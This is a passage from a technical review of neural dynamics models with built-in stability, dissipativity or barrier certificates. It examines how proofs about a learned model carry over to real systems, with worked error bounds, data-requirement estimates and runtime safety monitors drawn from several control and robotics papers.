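The clearest sign of a cost comes from Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. They build in incremental dissipativity, which compares two copies of a system under different inputs. For a mechanical system with force u and velocity y, the condition is

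V_{k+1} − V_k ≤ Δy_k Δu_k,

where Δ denotes the difference between the copies and V is the energy stored in that difference. The copies can therefore move apart only as far as the difference in their inputs supplies the energy.

The network computes its weights from free parameters, using formulas that ensure the weights always satisfy a matrix inequality. The inequality implies that the network is dissipative, so training can use ordinary gradient descent without losing this property. One step chooses a scale factor large enough to outweigh the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix, then divides all the weights on the state and the input by that factor. This makes dissipativity easy to enforce, but the construction also excludes some dissipative networks because the inequality is sufficient but not necessary.

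Luong and Moon tested the method on a mass with a spring and damper and on robot arms with two and three joints. The arms have constant mass, damping and stiffness matrices, so they are linear and simpler than real arms, whose inertia changes with pose. The table gives the mean prediction error, multiplied by 100, for an ordinary network and the dissipative one.

| System | Noise | Ordinary, 100 samples | Dissipative, 100 samples | Ordinary, 200 samples | Dissipative, 200 samples |
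|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | Yes | 38.9 | 14.3 | 5.02 | 4.42 |
| Mass and spring | No | 11.1 | 8.21 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Two joints | Yes | 32.8 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| Two joints | No | 23.2 | 14.7 | 6.96 | 11.0 |
| Three joints | Yes | 20.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.95 |
| Three joints | No | 10.3 | 5.84 | 2.44 | 5.79 |

With 100 samples, the constraint reduced the error in all six cases. With 200, the ordinary network was more accurate in five of the six. The pattern is clearest in the last row, where doubling the data cut the ordinary network's error by three quarters but barely changed the dissipative network's. This would be expected if bias, rather than lack of data, now limited the dissipative network's accuracy.

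Luong and Moon emphasise their results with little data. In a separate comparison, they describe the dissipative network as more reliable, although the ordinary network had lower error on all three systems. They also tested a continuous-time model that enforces dissipativity by projection. Its errors were two to four times those of the ordinary network, and it took over six hours to train on the mass-spring system, compared with about eight minutes for their new method.

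The paper proves that all three real systems have the imposed property in continuous time, but they may not quite have it after sampling. Suppose two identical copies of a system are at rest and only one is pushed during the next step. If y_k is the velocity at the start of the step, the two velocities are still equal, so the right side of the condition is zero. By the end of the step the copies differ, so V has risen above zero and the condition fails for any positive definite V. The network can satisfy the condition only if its predicted velocity jumps as soon as the force changes, unlike the velocity of a real mass. This mismatch shrinks as the time step gets shorter. It may account for part of the remaining error, and so may the construction's needless exclusion of some models, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

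### When stability is a design requirement

In learning from demonstration, the model is a plan for the robot's motion, so there are no true dynamics to get wrong. The designer builds in stability because the robot should finish at its goal. The question is then how closely a stable model can follow the demonstration.

*Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds* adapts Manek and Kolter's projection to curved spaces such as the set of all orientations of a gripper. No continuous motion on that space can reach one goal from every starting orientation, so the guarantee allows a finite set of exceptions. The experiments transferred ten handwriting shapes to two curved spaces, with four demonstrations of each, and compared the method with SDS-RM, which is based on mixtures of Gaussians. On the orientation shapes, the root-mean-square distance from the demonstrations was 0.10 to 0.33 for one version of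 the new method and 0.93 to 1.39 for SDS-RM. On the other space, it was 0.0020 to 0.0079 for the new method and 0.0071 to 0.0159 for SDS-RM. A real robot arm learned from 20 demonstrations to place a book on a shelf, and succeeded from starting poses it had not seen.

These numbers are training errors, and SDS-RM also guarantees stability, so we cannot tell from them whether stability reduced accuracy. Training begins by fitting an unconstrained nominal model to the same demonstrations, so a test was possible, but the paper does not compare that model's accuracy with that of the finished stable model.

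*Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) compares stable and unconstrained models as one network learns up to 26 motions in sequence without seeing the earlier demonstrations again. This network generates the weights of a separate dynamics model for each motion. Stable dynamics models substantially improved the results, especially when the generating network was small. A likely reason is that learning a new motion disturbs the weights for the old ones. A stable model still ends at its goal after such a disturbance, whereas an unconstrained one may drift away from it.

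Stability also made some motions harder to reproduce. One data set used by Auddy and colleagues contains handwritten letters, including an "o", which starts close to where it ends. If V depends only on the pen's position, it is near zero at the start and cannot keep falling while the pen travels round the loop. They gave both the dynamics and V an extra input, a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the motion. V can then be large at the start even if the pen is already near its goal. The clock also lets the model produce two directions of motion at a point where the stroke crosses itself, which a model based on position alone cannot do, with or without a constraint. Adding the clock reduced the stable model's error on both of their two-dimensional data sets.

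## What does a proof about the model establish about the real system?

A projection layer guarantees that V falls along the model's trajectories. This guarantee extends to the real system's trajectories only if the model is accurate enough. No architecture can ensure that accuracy, so a claim about the real system needs a separate bound on the model's error.

### Carrying the proof over

Let f be the real dynamics, g a model that satisfies the decrease condition, and E(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ the model's error at x. On the real system,

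V̇ = ∇Vᵀg + ∇Vᵀ(f − g) ≤ −αV + ‖∇V‖E.

The certificate bounds the first term and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the second. V therefore falls at every state where

E(x) < αV(x)/‖∇V(x)‖.

The right-hand side is the margin for error. The converse follows from the earlier result on the least possible error. At a state where V does not decrease under the real system's dynamics, every model that V certifies has an error at least as large as the margin. If the real system is unstable, such a state exists for every V.

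The condition is stricter than necessary, because only the part of the error along ∇V affects how V changes. With V = x₁² + x₂², a model can be badly wrong about how fast the state circles the origin without invalidating the proof. But a modeller who knows only the size of the error has to assume that all of it points in the direction that increases V fastest.

### Arriving near the equilibrium

For V = ‖x‖², the margin is α‖x‖/2, which shrinks to zero at the equilibrium. If α = 1 and the error is 0.05 everywhere, the argument holds only at distances greater than 0.1 from the equilibrium.

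A sharper proof could not close this gap. Suppose the model is ẋ = −0.5x, with its equilibrium at x = 0, and the real system is ẋ = −0.5x + 0.05. The error is 0.05 at every state, and the real system settles at x = 0.1, exactly where the argument stops working. Only arrival in a neighbourhood of the model's equilibrium carries over to the real system, not convergence to the equilibrium itself.

The real state may also leave that neighbourhood again, but only by a bounded distance. Suppose V falls everywhere outside a ball of radius μ around the equilibrium and lies between ε‖x‖² and M‖x‖². Inside the ball V is at most Mμ², and it can't rise above that value once the state has entered, so the state stays within √(M/ε)μ of the equilibrium. When M/ε = 100, this bound is ten times the radius of the ball. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy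 and Khorrami, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a V that falls under every disturbance up to a known size. Requiring V to do so is one remedy for an inexact model.

The real system can converge to the equilibrium only if the model error E(x) is zero there. For V = ‖x‖², it is enough that E(x) ≤ c‖x‖ with c < α/2. The modeller therefore has to know exactly where the real equilibrium is, and fairly accurately how the system behaves near it.

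### The CoILS theorem

Min and colleagues use the training data to bound the model's error. Their method, CoILS, trains a model that the learned controller u*(x) provably stabilises, and their theorem extends this guarantee to the real system.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_f and L_f* | Lipschitz constants: the most that the real velocity and the model's velocity can change per unit of distance in state and input |
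| δ | The largest distance from any pair (x, u*(x)), with x in the domain X, to the nearest recorded pair |
| e | The model's largest error at any recorded pair |
| r | The radius of a ball around the equilibrium |
| M_r | The largest value of ‖∇V‖ in X outside that ball |
| ε_pd | The coefficient of the quadratic term in V, which ensures V ≥ ε_pd‖x‖² |

If

(L_f + L_f*)δ + e < αε_pd r²/M_r,

then, according to the theorem, every trajectory of the real system that starts in X under the learned controller reaches the ball.

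The left side of the condition bounds the model's error at an unrecorded pair. Between that pair and its nearest recorded neighbour, the real velocity changes by at most L_fδ and the model's by at most L_f*δ. At the neighbour, the two velocities differ by at most e. Outside the ball, V is at least ε_pd r², so the certificate guarantees that V decreases at a rate of at least αε_pd r² under the model. The model's error can reduce that rate by at most M_r times the left side. If the condition holds, V therefore still decreases at some minimum rate in the real system while the trajectory is outside the ball. Since V cannot go below zero, the trajectory must reach the ball.

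This proof assumes that the trajectory stays in X, where the error bound holds, but nothing in the theorem ensures it. Suppose X is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and V = 0.25x₁² + x₂². A state at (0.9, 0.9) has V ≈ 1.01 and can move to (1.1, 0.8), where V ≈ 0.94. V has fallen, yet the state has left the square and entered a region without data. The usual repair is to start inside a sublevel set of V that lies entirely within X. Here the largest one is V ≤ 0.25, an ellipse that covers about 39% of the square. (The proof also states that V is at least αε_pd r² outside the ball, where it should have ε_pd r². This slip does not affect the conclusion.)

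### How much data the condition demands

CoILS uses ε_pd = 0.5. With α = 1, r = 0.1 and M_r = 10, the margin on the right side is 0.0005. Suppose the states and inputs fill a three-dimensional cube of side 1 and the experimenter records 100,000 points on a regular grid. The centre of a grid cell is then about 0.019 from the nearest recorded point. Even if the model fits every recorded point perfectly, L_f + L_f* would have to be below 0.027, so the system's velocity could hardly change from one side of the cube to the other.

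If L_f + L_f* is 2 instead, δ must be below 0.00025. That takes about 42 billion grid points, and one more state variable raises the number to about 250 trillion.

Min and colleagues do not check whether their own experiments meet the condition. On their inverted pendulum, one unit of torque changes the angular acceleration by 26.7, so L_f is at least 26.7. Even if their 100,000 samples lay on a regular grid, δ would be about 0.16 and L_fδ would be above 4. With α = 5, M_r = 10 and a ball as large as r = 1, the margin is only 0.25. The learned controller still stabilised the true pendulum, so a controller can work even when the condition is far from met.

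The theorem is this pessimistic partly because it combines the smallest V outside the ball with the largest gradient in the domain, although the two usually occur at different states. If V = 0.5‖x‖² near the equilibrium, the margin at a distance of 0.1 is αV/‖∇V‖ = 0.05, a hundred times the figure above. But L_f remains a problem in any version of the argument because it is a property of the unknown system, and the data provide only a lower bound on it, the steepest change observed.

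### Does a larger α help?

The margin is proportional to α, but demanding faster convergence by raising α helps only up to the rate at which V falls on the real system. Suppose that ∇Vᵀf = −α₀V at some state. If the modeller sets α above α₀, the model's error there is at least (α − α₀)V/‖∇V‖. Subtracting this unavoidable error from the margin αV/‖∇V‖ leaves α₀V/‖∇V‖, however large α is.

The slow system ẋ = −0.1x from the earlier discussion of bias shows the effect. With V = x², α₀ is 0.2. Setting α = 0.2 gives a margin of 0.1|x|, and the model can be exact. Raising α to 1 increases the margin to 0.5|x|, but the model's error is then at least 0.4|x|, which again leaves 0.1|x| for other errors.

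### The barrier version

On the boundary of a safe set, h = 0 and the barrier condition allows h to stay constant. Any outward error, however small, can therefore carry the real system across. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, use a known result about how far it can get. If the error is at most E and ‖∇h‖ is at most L, then on the real system

ḣ ≥ −γh − LE,

and the slightly larger set where h ≥ −LE/γ is forward invariant.

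Suppose the system that must stay between −1 and 1 is modelled with h = 1 − x² and γ = 1. If the real velocity can exceed the model's by 0.05, the real state can drift out to about 1.05. A designer who knows the error bound can compensate by building in a smaller set. With h = 0.9 − x², the model stays between about −0.95 and 0.95, and the real system never passes 1.

### A plan and a forecast

Auddy and colleagues call Manek and Kolter's joint training of dynamics and V "verifiably stable". That description is fair when the model is a robot's motion plan, as in learning from demonstration. The proof then establishes that the planned motion ends at the goal. In the transfer argument, f is then the robot's actual motion, so E is the tracking error.

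This error can be large. Kumar and colleagues point out that a learned velocity field may require speeds or torques that the robot cannot produce, because the model learns those limits only from the demonstrations. Their supervisor, which overrides unsafe commands, instead uses the robot's own dynamics. It divides positions and velocities into cells and computes every cell the robot might enter next under each available acceleration. From this map it constructs a backup controller that brings the robot to a neighbourhood of the goal in finite time while avoiding obstacles. This guarantee also assumes a fixed bound on all remaining errors, including those in measurement and torque, but engineers can estimate that bound from the robot without knowing anything about the learned model.

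Fitting a stable model to an existing system, such as a power grid, does not make the system stable. When the model is used for forecasting, its certificate is therefore an assumption about the real system, and this assumption must be justified with data before the proof can be applied to that system.

### Missing warnings

People often forecast a system to learn whether it is about to become unsafe. A model with a built-in barrier function cannot provide that warning. In the earlier one-variable example, suppose the real system is at x = 0.9 and keeps moving outward at a speed of 0.5. It will cross the limit at 1 after 0.2 time units, but the model predicts that x will gradually approach 1 and never reach it. An alarm that sounds when the model predicts h < 0 will therefore never sound, whatever the data or weights.

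A model with built-in global stability has the same defect, because it predicts a return to rest after any disturbance. Failures to recover never occur when a controller is trained in such a model, so the training does not teach it to avoid them.

Mootz and colleagues show that a warning can be missing even when the model has no error. They study safety filters that work on a compressed representation of the state, such as an encoding of a camera image. In a simple version of their example, the state is (x₁, x₂), the encoder keeps only x₁, and

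ẋ₁ = u,  ẋ₂ = x₂,  h = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

The model ẋ₁ = u is exact, but it omits x₂. With u = 0 and x₁ = 0, a system that starts at x₂ = 0 stays safe forever, while one that starts at x₂ = 0.01 becomes unsafe after about 4.6 time units because x₂ grows exponentially. The representation x₁ and the input u are identical in both cases, so a monitor that receives only x₁ and u cannot distinguish them. Mootz and colleagues prove that no function of the representation can certify safety for such a system.

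The problem is milder if the missing variable has a limited effect. If x₂ entered h only through 0.5 tanh(x₂), the designer could subtract 0.5 from the barrier and certify safety again. In general, Mootz and colleagues add a second margin to LE/γ. They choose a reference state for each representation and find the most that h can drop from its value there to its value at any reachable state with the same representation. In their cart-pole tests, they could tell which learned encoders had a useful safety bound from this margin, but not from the model's error.

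### Fitting first and verifying afterwards

The main alternative is to fit an unconstrained model and search for V later. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) fit a network with one hidden layer to the dynamics, then train V and a controller for that network. A solver called dReal either proves that the conditions hold outside a small ball or returns a possible counterexample, which is added to the training set. It checks that ∇Vᵀg < −β, where β exceeds the largest gradient of V times a bound on the model's error. That bound is the sum of two Lipschitz constants, multiplied by δ, plus the largest error at the known samples. The later CoILS theorem uses the same bound.

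For a vehicle that follows a path, Zhou and colleagues report a Lipschitz constant below 45 for the real system and 108 for the network, with δ = 0.0001 and a largest sample error of 0.007. These give an error bound of 0.0223. The gradient of V is at most 4.43, so the error can change V̇ by at most 0.099, just under their β of 0.1. With δ this small, a grid over a two-dimensional disc of radius 0.8, the radius of their verified region, needs about 100 million points, and more once the input is included. For a Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables and no input, they used 9 million samples.

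Zhou and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium itself by assuming that the designer knows the linearised system there. A standard linear controller then has a quadratic Lyapunov function whose region of attraction covers the ball that dReal left out. On the oscillator, they certified a region of attraction comparable to the one they obtained from the true equations. They tested the method only on systems with few variables.

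*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies the same error bound to one subsystem at a time, so the grid has to cover that subsystem, its neighbours and its disturbance rather than the whole network.

Both routes need the same bound on the model's error. Building in the certificate only removes the need for a separate proof about the model. Fitting first has an advantage when the real system lacks the property, because an unconstrained model can become accurate, and the search for V will then correctly fail. A failed search is ambiguous, but a model with a built-in certificate produces a valid V whatever data it is fitted to.

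### Learning a certificate from trajectories

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) avoid the dynamics model altogether in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*. They record n trajectories from random starting states and look for a function V that decreases, with some margin, along all of them. If they find one, with high confidence the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition anywhere is at most k/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where k is the number of parameters in V. This guarantee is more useful than the conformal one for S²-NNDS because it covers whole trajectories rather than single states.

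In one experiment, researchers pushed a simulated four-legged robot and recorded how it recovered its stance. They trained V on 50,000 recoveries and tested it on 10,000 new ones. In the median of 30 trials, the violation rate was at most 1.11%, with 99% confidence.

Boffi and colleagues also use the probability to show that V decreases everywhere in a region except in a ball around the equilibrium. Under their bound, halving the ball's radius requires 4ᵖ times as many trajectories, where p is the number of state variables. The factor is 16 for a pendulum and 4,096 for a system with six state variables. The result also assumes that the real system is incrementally stable, a property close to contraction, so it can show that a learned V is nearly valid for a system already known to be stable, but not that an unfamiliar system is stable.

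They left open how much data is enough when the dynamics and the certificate are trained together, as in Manek and Kolter's method. The theorems for CoILS and for Zhou and colleagues' method give one answer, but they require samples throughout the state space, and the number needed grows exponentially with dimension. The later statistical work described next also learns certificates without a dynamics model, so it does not answer the question either.

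Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, bound the probability that a new trajectory violates the learned certificate, and their bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters. Their training algorithm tracks a subset of the trajectories that would have produced the same certificate on its own. The smaller this subset, the smaller the bound. The guarantee covers runs of a fixed length in discrete time. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends the approach to barrier functions in continuous time.

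A certificate may not be necessary to establish safety over a fixed length of time. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that one can instead check whether the recorded trajectories were safe. The arithmetic is the same as for S²-NNDS, so 459 independent safe runs are enough for the 99% guarantee, which now applies to whole runs. A certificate gives no stronger assurance about the next run, because every unsafe run violates it and a safe run may violate it too. Its advantage is that an engineer might use it to design a controller. Checking recorded trajectories can't establish stability, because no finite run shows that a system will eventually converge.

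These statistical guarantees assume that new runs start from the same distribution as the recorded ones and that the system has not changed. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a method that gives a deterministic safety guarantee for unknown discrete-time systems, but the method relies on Lipschitz bounds and samples on a grid.

### Monitoring and repair

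A monitor checks the certificate while the system runs. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, observe a state x_n and its successor x_{n+1} a time Δt later, and test whether

(h(x_{n+1}) − h(x_n))/Δt + h(x_n) ≥ 0.

This approximates the barrier condition with γ = 1 and needs no model. The approximation error is proportional to Δt. States that fail the test become training data for a new barrier function and, if necessary, a new controller.

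Yu and colleagues tested this repair method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone safe 94.0% of the time, although the barrier condition held only 45.4% of the time, so a violated certificate is a poor sign of danger. After repair, the drone was safe 99.1% of the time and the condition held 90.7% of the time. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised the safe share to only 96.6%, so the certificate's extra warnings did help. But the condition still failed almost a tenth of the time after repair, so the repaired barrier function does not prove that the drone is safe, and they state that repair comes with no guarantee.

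Another of their monitors estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state or violate the barrier conditions. It relies only on an assumed limit on acceleration, not on a learned model of the dynamics. The calculation doesn't force the predicted state to stay inside the safe set, so it avoids the missing-warning problem. In the runs they show, the monitor predicted a violation of the barrier function before it predicted entry into the unsafe region.

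### Checks on a fitted model

The earlier held-out check computes the least possible error from measured velocities. A modeller can refine it by comparing ∇V(x)ᵀẋ with −αV(x), which separates states where V falls too slowly from states where it rises. Suppose training has produced V = x² with α = 1, and the real system is ẋ = −x + x³.

| State | ∇Vᵀẋ | −αV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.25 | V falls at the required rate |
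| x = 0.95 | −0.176 | −0.903 | V falls, but too slowly |
| x = 1.2 | 1.267 | −1.44 | V rises |

At 0.95 the model moves in the right direction at the wrong speed, and a smaller α would remove the error there. At 1.2 this V does not certify the real system for any decay rate. The test becomes unreliable near the equilibrium because V and its slope are small there. Velocity noise of 0.05 can flip the result at states within about 0.1 of zero.

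If the experimenter has trajectories but no velocity measurements, the test is whether V(x_{k+1}) ≤ e^(−αΔt)V(x_k). Without noise, a system that satisfies the decrease condition passes this test at every step, for any step size. The held-out data should be whole trajectories, preferably from starting states unlike those in the training set, because a flexible V can overfit to individual states and will then look valid at nearby states too. Passing the test at every sample is still only statistical evidence, as Dawson and colleagues say of zero training loss on the certificate conditions.

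It also helps to record where the projection layer is active and how large its corrections are. In the missing-warning example, the nominal model predicted a speed of 0.5 and the layer subtracted 0.394, and that correction provides the warning missing from the output. An active layer does not by itself indicate bias, since the nominal model may be wrong and the layer right. The direction of the remaining error is more informative. If the measured velocity lies uphill of the prediction wherever the layer is active, the certificate is forcing the model to converge too fast. If it lies downhill, the real system satisfies the condition with a margin, and training has probably got stuck in the dead zone, where the uphill part of the nominal model receives no training signal.

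The same dead zone makes the nominal model an unreliable forecast on its own. A separate network of the same size, trained on the same data without the certificate, is a better comparison. If it overtakes the constrained model on held-out data as the data set grows, as in most of Luong and Moon's tests, bias is the likely reason. The modeller can also run both models from the same states. Where the unconstrained network leaves the safe set or fails to settle, either model could be wrong, so new measurements would be most useful there, if it is safe to take them.
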